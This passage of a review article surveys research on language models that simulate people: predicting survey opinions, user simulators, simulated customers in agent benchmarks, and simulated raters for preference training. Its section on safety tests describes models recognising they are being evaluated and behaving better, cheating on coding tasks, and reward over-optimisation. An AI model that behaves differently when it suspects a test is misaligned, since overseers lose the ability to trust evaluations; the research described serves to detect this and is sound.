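Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor. Assistant training helped most in large models. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6, but the assistant version of the small OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4, below its base model. More reasoning before answering made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5.

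Results also varied widely by topic. For broad populations, Claude scored 67 on American opinion questions, 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38 on one of two sets of moral dilemmas. Predictions were less accurate for particular groups than for the general population, especially for groups defined by how religious they were. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differed, so the typical drop in accuracy is probably smaller.

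To see when assistant training helps, Hu and colleagues sorted questions by how divided people were, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. Across 13 pairs of models, training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76–24 on a question with two options. On the most divided questions, the base models did better.

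A further analysis separated two effects of the training. The first, probably a better grasp of the task, added 6.5 points, while the second, a narrower spread of predicted answers, subtracted 1.7 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend to split their answers almost evenly whatever the question. The base models' success on questions that divide people is therefore weaker evidence for the mixture-of-authors explanation than it seems.

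The assistants' high scores also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the assistants to state percentages because that method suited the assistants better. An assistant can therefore score well by forecasting public opinion, even if it cannot answer or write as a member of the public would.

### Training models to write like users

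Another approach is to train models directly on what people write and choose. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this for people who talk to AI assistants. Chatbots normally learn to produce the assistant's side of a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained a small Llama base model on 343,951 real conversations to produce the user's side. For each conversation, another model briefly summarized what the user wanted, so that researchers could later give the simulator a goal. The simulator, UserLM-8b, also learned to produce a special marker when a user would leave the conversation.

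UserLM-8b imitated users much better than GPT-4o did when prompted to write short messages with occasional typing errors. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the models played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. In 94% of cases, UserLM-8b continued to act like someone who wanted to know the answer. GPT-4o did so in 39% of cases and otherwise tended to answer the question itself.

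In the study by Naous and colleagues, training worked better when it started from a base model than from an assistant. Before this training, however, the Llama base model predicted users' messages worse than its assistant version did, with a perplexity of 48 compared with 21. The trained model, UserLM-8b, reached 4.3. The base model's worse result seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but their base models always continued a conversation already under way, while Naous and colleagues also included opening messages, which give a base model much less to imitate.

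When GPT-4o acted as the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information and often added demands that were not part of the task, which may have caused some of the failures.

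Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to correct this drift. They first trained UserLM-2.0 on users' messages, as its predecessor had been. They then had it take part in whole conversations and rewarded it for conveying the required information, stopping at the right time and writing messages that a detector classified as real. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that got past that detector but few others.

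The next table shows how often the simulated conversations were usable. A usable conversation conveyed at least 80% of the required information, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as copying the instructions, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors.

| Source of the user's messages | Required information conveyed | Passed as human | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
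| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant model, so a model can recover much of a user's style after assistant training. But a detector trained specifically on its messages could still recognise them, giving them an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for people's messages. The reward stage made the simulator more useful but also easier for a specialised detector to recognise, as the average before that stage was 25%. The simulator also struggled with longer tasks, and only 13% of conversations were usable when the user had seven things to convey.

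### Training models on people's choices and opinions

Centaur is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on choices from an earlier, smaller version of Binz and colleagues' collection of psychology experiments. On experiments outside its training data, its predictions of people's responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. The improvement carried over less well to the surveys and other tasks in SimBench, where Centaur scored 8.5, better than the original base model but well below the ordinary instruction-tuned model's 16.6.

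In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models to predict what share of each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates, chose each answer to 3,229 opinion questions from Pew's American surveys. They then tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

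The table shows the distance between predicted and real answers, where lower is better. The measure accounts for the order of the answers, so if the real answer is "somewhat likely", predicting "very likely" is a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely".

| Model | New Pew topics, best prompt | New Pew topics, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
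|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Before training, Llama-2-7B predicted people's answers about as poorly as an even split across the options, which would have an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Training removed roughly a third to two fifths of the error on unfamiliar questions. The models were still about three times as far from the real answers as another sample of people would be, since two samples of real people differed by only about 0.03.

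The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data. For Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 43% of the gap between the untrained model and the human baseline for these groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. Before training, naming a level of education in the prompt had not moved the model's answers closer to those of people with that education. This is a practical problem for the mixture account, because a short description may not be enough to make a base model imitate the right authors.

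These results concern groups. Individuals are harder to predict, and the Qwen model trained on social science experiments could barely predict them in new studies. More data would probably improve predictions about groups, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that a survey collection 25 times as large would reduce Mistral-7B's distance on the Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the distance between two samples of real people.

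## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

Recruiting hundreds of people to test each new version of an AI agent is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a user simulator play the customer. The simulator's faults affect the agent's score. A simulated customer who is too patient or too clear can make an agent look ready for the public when it is not.

### How such a test works

The software company Sierra created a widely used test of this kind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task combines four things:

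- a database of customers and their orders or flights, which the agent can read and change only through a fixed set of tools
- a policy that the agent must follow, such as a rule that an order can be exchanged only once
- an instruction for the simulated customer, which the agent never sees
- the correct final state of the database, plus any figures the agent has to tell the customer.

In one task, a model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent passes if its only change to the database is to record the bottle's return and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can vary because Yao and colleagues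 edited each instruction until only one final result was possible.

Software can do this check instantly, but the check misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still passes.

Yao and colleagues also measured reliability by repeating tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, they estimate the chance that *k* attempts would all succeed as

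$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average this over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, the chance of two successes is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. Even that figure may flatter the agent, since one model played the customer from the same instruction every time. Eight real people with Davis's problem would probably differ more from each other.

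### An easy customer and a difficult one

An invented example shows how the customer affects the score. Dana Reed wants to move her flight to Boston to the afternoon and pay with a gift card. A model playing her might open with, "Hello! I'm Dana Reed, booking K4T9QP. Please move my 9 a.m. flight to Boston on 12 June to the 2 p.m. one and charge my gift card." The agent has to find the booking, check that the policy allows the change, and make it once she confirms.

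A real Dana might write only "need to change my flight". When the agent asks for her booking number, she answers "no idea, its the boston one". The agent has to ask her name, find her profile, notice that she has two trips to Boston and ask which one she means. After she says "june", it has to offer her the afternoon flights, work out which flight she means by "the first one" and ask how she wants to pay. It can then check the policy and change the booking.

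The first conversation has about three steps that can go wrong, and the second has about nine. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time in both conversations, it helps the first Dana correctly in 86% of cases (0.95³) and the second in 63% (0.95⁹).

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University measured this effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by replacing the simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 Americans to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and also had 31 models play the same customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

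The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the easiest simulated customers. The 63.6% rate comes from 495 conversations, so chance would typically move it by only about two percentage points.

The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

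| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest another approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also revealed more at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used 32% of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer gave only a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight messages to finish. The customer simulated by GPT-4o wrote full sentences, stated which order it was and how to refund the money, and finished in three messages.

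Simulated customers were calmer than human ones when something went wrong. In one airline task, the booking number turned out to belong to a different trip. The human customer twice wrote "Wrong reservation", while the customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to help find the right one. Some people complained that the fees were ridiculous, but simulators more often made a polite new suggestion. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by searching all messages for certain words, so the totals include some messages that were unrelated to errors.

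This cooperative style fits what assistant training rewards. The researchers did not vary the habits one at a time, so the study does not show how much each one raised the agent's score. The human customers were also playing a role, and could ask for the wrong product because they misread their instructions, a mistake real shoppers are less likely to make. The researchers discarded conversations in which participants played their part badly, but this may also have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause.

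To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover the customer's behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate and one covers the ratings given afterwards. The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the two figures divided by their sum. For politeness in the table, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100. One group of people compared with the others averaged 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the small GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

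### Satisfied customers

After each conversation, the customer filled in a survey about the agent. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of two points, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, on a five-step scale. It rated task completion slightly more strictly than people did. A developer relying on these ratings would overestimate how pleasant the agent is to deal with, and the error would spread if the ratings were used as training data.

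People also disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Both verdicts are needed because each can miss problems that the other catches. A customer may be satisfied because the agent claims to have refunded the right card, when it actually refunded another. Checking the database would reveal that error, but not that the agent asked the same question four times.

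### Two attempts to fix the simulators

One possible remedy is to tell the model how real customers behave. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks with a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
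| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall similarity to people | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customers became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But they now expressed doubt twice as often as people and showed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Their overall similarity to people fell, and the agent's success rates with them moved further from its success rates with people. The test used one prompt and one small model, so a better prompt may exist, but listing true facts about customers was not enough to make the simulation more realistic overall.

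Models trained specifically to imitate users did not match real people either. The four in the study scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so it is not evidence of realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also gave 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. These lapses are a further reason to doubt that GPT-4o's lower scores with UserLM-8b on mathematics and programming tasks were more realistic. The study did not test the newer UserLM-2.0.

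### Customers in four countries

Changing the simulator can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two developers who used different simulators could therefore report a nine-point difference as progress even if their agents were equally good.

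The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose the 18 by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

With American customers, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The simulator therefore seemed to underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones, whereas the Carnegie Mellon simulators mostly overestimated it.

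Much of this difference comes from defining difficulty by the simulator's own results. A task entered the hardest group only if all five simulated attempts failed, so people could not do worse than the simulator there. Likewise, they could not do better on tasks where all five simulated attempts succeeded. Some tasks would also have entered the hardest group by chance. A task that succeeds with the simulator 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five attempts, and it may well succeed on a sixth.

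Averaged over all 18 tasks, the success rate was 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, an error in the same direction as at Carnegie Mellon. But this gap is smaller than the variation Seshadri and colleagues found when they made minor changes to the simulator's prompt, such as limiting polite words or adding a name and city. With those changes, the simulator's average ranged from 46.7% to 55.6%.

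The simulator matched some groups of people better than others. The next table covers customers aged 18 to 34. The middle column gives the average gap between human and simulated success across the six levels of difficulty.

| Customers | Average gap, in points | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
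| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups is less likely to be. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The average gaps between these groups and the simulator were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

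The simulator could also mislead a developer about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. In the conversations with people, the customer was usually at fault, for example by misunderstanding something or completing only part of the task. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might never work on how it handles a confused customer.

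### A more favourable result

A simulator that doesn't behave like real users can still be useful if it ranks assistants correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with mathematics or writing a document, then rated them. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the assistants.

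When given a simple prompt to simulate mathematics students, GPT-4o wrote an average of 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a profile of each user drawn from the real conversation, such as how long the person's messages were and how they asked for clarification. This cut the average to 24 words. They then grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, and compared how people and the simulation ranked the 27 groups. The profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Simulating users this way cost less than 3% as much as using people.

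The mathematics result is better than it looks, because the same rater's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings even on real conversations. Replacing the people with simulated users lowered the correlation by only another 0.06. The drop was larger for documents, because the rater's correlation on real conversations was higher, at 0.89.

Besides being limited to two tasks, the study provides little evidence about whether a simulator can separate the best assistants from each other, because people gave most of the assistants similar ratings for documents and only the two weakest stood out. The profiles may also have given the simulator hints about people's ratings. A person who grew curt because the assistant was poor could be described as curt in their profile, which would help the simulator reproduce the low rating.

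The profiles helped here and the Carnegie Mellon prompt did not, probably in part because each profile described one real person, while the prompt gave every simulated customer the same instruction to behave like customers in general.

### Faults planted in simulated users

Many developers judge simulators by whether they sound human, and simulators can already do well by that standard. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that annotators who read 64 conversations could tell simulated users from real ones only 51.6% of the time. But such scores can depend on the judge. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the judging model sometimes changed the ranking of closely matched simulators. It also found that simulated users who seemed realistic could still have an unrealistic range of vocabulary.

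Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the scores used to measure how realistic simulated users are. The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the evaluation company Arena, simulated people who had worked with agents on things such as apps, games and designs. They then introduced ten faults, one at a time, and checked whether the scores fell.

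| Planted fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses the errors of one chosen agent |
| Inherited dissatisfaction | Stays critical because the real user's first agent was poor |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Leaves before checking the work |
| Early disclosure | States every requirement at the start |
| Different goal | Asks for another product |
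| No constraints | Drops the user's firm requirements |
| Different persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Helping to debug | Finds the agent's mistakes and suggests fixes |
| Different language | Switches language after the first message |

The researchers counted a fault as caught if at least one score in a suite reliably fell. The *SimulatorArena* and SWE-Together suites each caught six faults, the VISTA suite caught five, and the Carnegie Mellon index caught none. No suite caught favouritism, although this fault can change which agent wins a comparison.

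The Carnegie Mellon index probably failed because it averages features such as message length and politeness over many conversations. A user can ask for the wrong product and still be just as brief and polite. The test also used only the part of the index that covers behaviour, on tasks very different from the customer service tasks it was designed for.

Some scores ranked faulty simulated users above sound ones. A useful score should nearly always rank a group of sound simulations above a group of faulty ones, while a useless score would do so half the time. When every user in the faulty group approved broken work, the sound group won only 1% of the time on the best of VISTA's scores. A developer who used that score to select simulated users would end up with ones that approve broken work.

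Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own suite, which compares simulated sessions with real ones on the ranking of agents, the behaviour of users as a group, and each user's goal, requirements and manner. It caught all ten faults, but this is less surprising because the same team chose them. Its measures of group behaviour could not detect the problem when only half of the simulated users approved broken work. A filter strict enough to reject 95% of individual simulations with a wrong goal, persona or similar fault also rejected 90% of the sound ones.

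The team used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking of agents closest to the real one, but simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5 and another model were more faithful to people's behaviour.

Two of the conversations show these faults arising without anyone planting them. In one, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only text to paste into an image generator, and the simulated user called both "perfect". In the other, a real user had complained that a program was "not updating". The simulated user knew too much and did part of the agent's job by naming the faulty line of code and explaining how to fix it.

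### Safety tests with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to look for harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or responding badly to someone in distress. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates this. An auditor model plays the user, makes up the rest of the setting, including any tool results, and tries to provoke a particular behaviour in the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

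An unrealistic simulated user can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave better than it would with the public. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists implausible user behaviour among the giveaways that developers can avoid. Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages, and gave the test scenarios more believable detail. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But they also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, so a better score after such a change does not necessarily mean a safer model.

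A model can also suspect that it is being tested without stating this in its output. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore showed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one from a real coding session, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the Petri transcript half the time. It did so 4.6% of the time at first, and 32.8% of the time after the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often the tested model cheated on its coding task.

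Even 32.8% may be too favourable. *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges comparing two transcripts consider a transcript more realistic when they see it second. Such comparisons also made tests look 28 to 45 percentage points more realistic than Claude Sonnet 4.5's own ratings of single transcripts implied. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was only 4 to 7 points.

Later work has improved coding tests further. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) ran the tested models inside the software that real users work with. Five models, each judging its own transcripts, chose these tests over ordinary Petri ones 62% to 82% of the time. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continued real sessions and checked whether the continuations looked less real than the original sessions.

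Tests for sycophancy and distress mostly take place in ordinary chats, which have been harder to make realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a generator that uses base models, which can write single user messages that are hard to tell from real ones. This did not make whole tests more realistic. The main giveaways were now the harmful subject matter and the unnatural course of the conversation, rather than the wording.

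Models can also mistake real users for simulated ones. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other, it most often took the harmful ones for tests, followed by those in which the user was vulnerable or in an unusual situation. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would therefore raise some suspicion. But a model that becomes more careful whenever it suspects a test might also do so with some real people in trouble, which would make the test less misleading than it seems.

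OpenAI replays real users' conversations instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how the researchers take a conversation that someone had with an earlier model, keep it up to a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million such conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 took the usual evaluations for tests 99.72% of the time, compared with 5.12% for the replayed conversations and 5.38% for real use.

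Replaying a real conversation works for one reply at a time. The user's next message responded to the old model's reply, so it may make no sense after the new model's. Developers still need a person or a simulator to continue the conversation if they want to find out whether a model gives in after a user has objected three times, or how it treats someone who becomes more desperate because of its replies.

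Simulated users in tests of AI agents need to do more than look real, because a judge may mistake a simulated transcript for a real one even if a person in distress would not act that way. Simulated depressed patients tend to report every symptom, so a model that responds well to them may still miss depression in someone who mentions only trouble sleeping.

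## Simulated raters in alignment data

Developers have long paid people for the ratings used to train models, but models increasingly supply those ratings instead. If simulated users rate too generously, a model trained on their ratings learns to write whatever those users overrate.

### How choices train a model

The usual method has four steps:

1. A model that already follows instructions writes two replies to each of several thousand requests.
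2. A rater picks the better reply in each pair.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices.
4. The developer trains the original model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The third step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies:

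$$P(\text{rater prefers } A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices.

A simulated rater can replace a person in the second step, and again when the developer compares the finished model with a rival.

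### Being right and answering as people would

A developer who wants to know which of two replies gives the correct dose of a medicine needs an accurate judge. It helps if the judge is knowledgeable and gives the same verdict every time.

A model's knowledge and consistency can make its ratings misleading when a developer wants to know which reply patients would find clearer. A model with medical knowledge may rate an explanation as clear even though it skips a step that patients need. Telling the model to answer as a patient may not help, because its knowledge can affect the rating even when the simulated patient claims not to have it. If the model always picks the same reply, its ratings also don't show how much patients disagree.

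Simulated raters are most commonly scored by how often they agree with people, and this favours a judge that always picks the majority's choice over one that reproduces the variation in people's choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picks A 60% of the time, as people do, agrees 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a general version of this for their own measure. When the labels are categories, the ideal judge under that measure always predicts the majority vote.

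### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried to imitate human raters, including their inconsistency, to study training methods cheaply. Their simulated choices cost about a fiftieth of what crowd workers charged.

The 13 simulated raters were built from three OpenAI models by varying the prompts, the examples in them and the answer format. One rater was told to prefer long replies and another to prefer short ones. For training data, the software also reversed a random 25% of the choices to imitate how one person's judgements vary.

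Before these reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowd worker. The researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 crowd worker applicants who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68% agreement, so agreement alone did not justify using 13 raters and adding errors. The reason for doing so appeared in training. A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so some of its scores are wrong. Training a model to score higher improves its replies at first, but it later learns to produce replies that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, and raters begin to like its replies less. This decline is called *over-optimisation*.

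Dubois and colleagues found that output quality rose and then declined as training continued on feedback from crowd workers or from their noisy simulated raters, but they did not see the decline with feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4's choices hardly varied, which probably made them easy for a reward model to learn. One judgement differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated raters and 0.10 for GPT-4. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

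The simulator also ranked training methods and existing models almost exactly as crowd workers did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training on feedback from the raters that behaved most like people did not produce the best model. The table shows how often crowd workers preferred each model's replies to those of text-davinci-003.

| Source of the choices used in training | Win rate with crowd workers |
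|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (before preference training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with random reversals | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy raters for research on training methods, and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use. They contrast their simulator with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which also trains on a model's judgements but adds no noise because it is meant to improve the model, not imitate raters.

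### When 60 to 40 becomes unanimous

People disagree more about some pairs of replies than others. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a detailed reply to a short one, and 90 of 100 prefer an accurate reply to one with an error. A simulated rater that always sides with the majority makes both preferences unanimous. Randomly reversing some of its choices adds disagreement to both pairs, regardless of how much people disagree about each.

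The Bradley–Terry formula gives detail an advantage of ln(60/40), or 0.41 points, for a 60–40 split, and gives accuracy an advantage of 2.20 points for a 90–10 split. No finite advantage produces a 100% preference, so the table is based on the assumption that training on unanimous choices stops at 99%. A second assumption is that the two advantages add up.

| | People's choices | Unanimous choices | Unanimous choices, 25% reversed |
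|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of detail | 0.41 | 4.60 | 1.10 |
| Advantage of accuracy | 2.20 | 4.60 | 1.10 |
| Chance of preferring a short, accurate reply to a detailed one with an error | 86% | 50% | 50% |

The reward model trained on unanimous choices no longer reflects that people care more about accuracy than about detail. The reversals make the model less extreme but do not restore this preference. Real simulated raters would lose less of this information, because raters built on different models sometimes disagree, and do so more often on close calls.

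The model trained with these scores also loses variety. If it initially wrote detailed replies half the time and the penalty for change were moderate (β = 1 in the assistant-training formula given earlier), training on people's choices would raise that share to 60%. Training on the unanimous choices would raise it to 99%, so the model would almost never write the short reply that 40% of people prefer.

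Even correct proportions don't show whether each rater is consistent. If 100 raters split 60–40 in favor of longer replies, 40 people might always want short ones, or all 100 might waver. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases, although an assistant could satisfy the consistent raters by learning what each person likes.

### Why human raters disagree

AlpacaFarm reverses some simulated preferences at random, as if a person's unusual choices were accidents, but later studies have mostly found reasons for such choices. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in preference data into ten types. Most disagreements had causes such as underspecified requests or differences in the style of the replies. Standard reward models and model judges did not account for these disagreements.

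Raters also have lasting habits. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term *human label variation* for plausible differences in labeling that are not errors. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Agreement between pairs of them was only 0.31 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One chose "neutral" most often, and another gave the most "contradiction" labels. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also traced disagreement mainly to stable differences between raters.

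Demographic persona prompts would probably miss much of the variation in human raters' labels. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that this variation may come more from differences in how individuals react to particular texts than from the raters' characteristics or the texts alone.

Some disagreement, however, comes from carelessness. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers agreed with each other barely more than chance, while models agreed with each other much more. A simulator that faithfully copied those crowd workers would be of little use for training.

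Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two collections of human ratings for very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such inconsistencies were common, though some may reflect real differences between the items. Asking a rater to judge the identical item again avoids this problem, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes doing this to monitor raters' quality.

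A rough comparison suggests that AlpacaFarm's reversals were too frequent to represent this kind of wavering. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. If a perfectly steady rater's choices are reversed 25% of the time, two judgements of the same pair will differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), because they differ whenever exactly one is reversed. A reversal rate of about 13% would produce the 23%. Choosing between two chatbot replies may, however, be harder than answering a survey question.

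Without added noise, models have the opposite fault of being too consistent. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) had a Llama model rate the empathy in 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.99. Agreement was 0.80 between two different models and notably lower between models and crowd workers.

### Predicting where people will split

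A simulated rater could preserve disagreement by predicting how people's ratings would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on ratings of hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

Asking a model what share of raters would choose a label worked much better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. When raters disagreed on an item, asking for the share gave the more accurate split in 98% of comparisons. Running one model judge repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of people.

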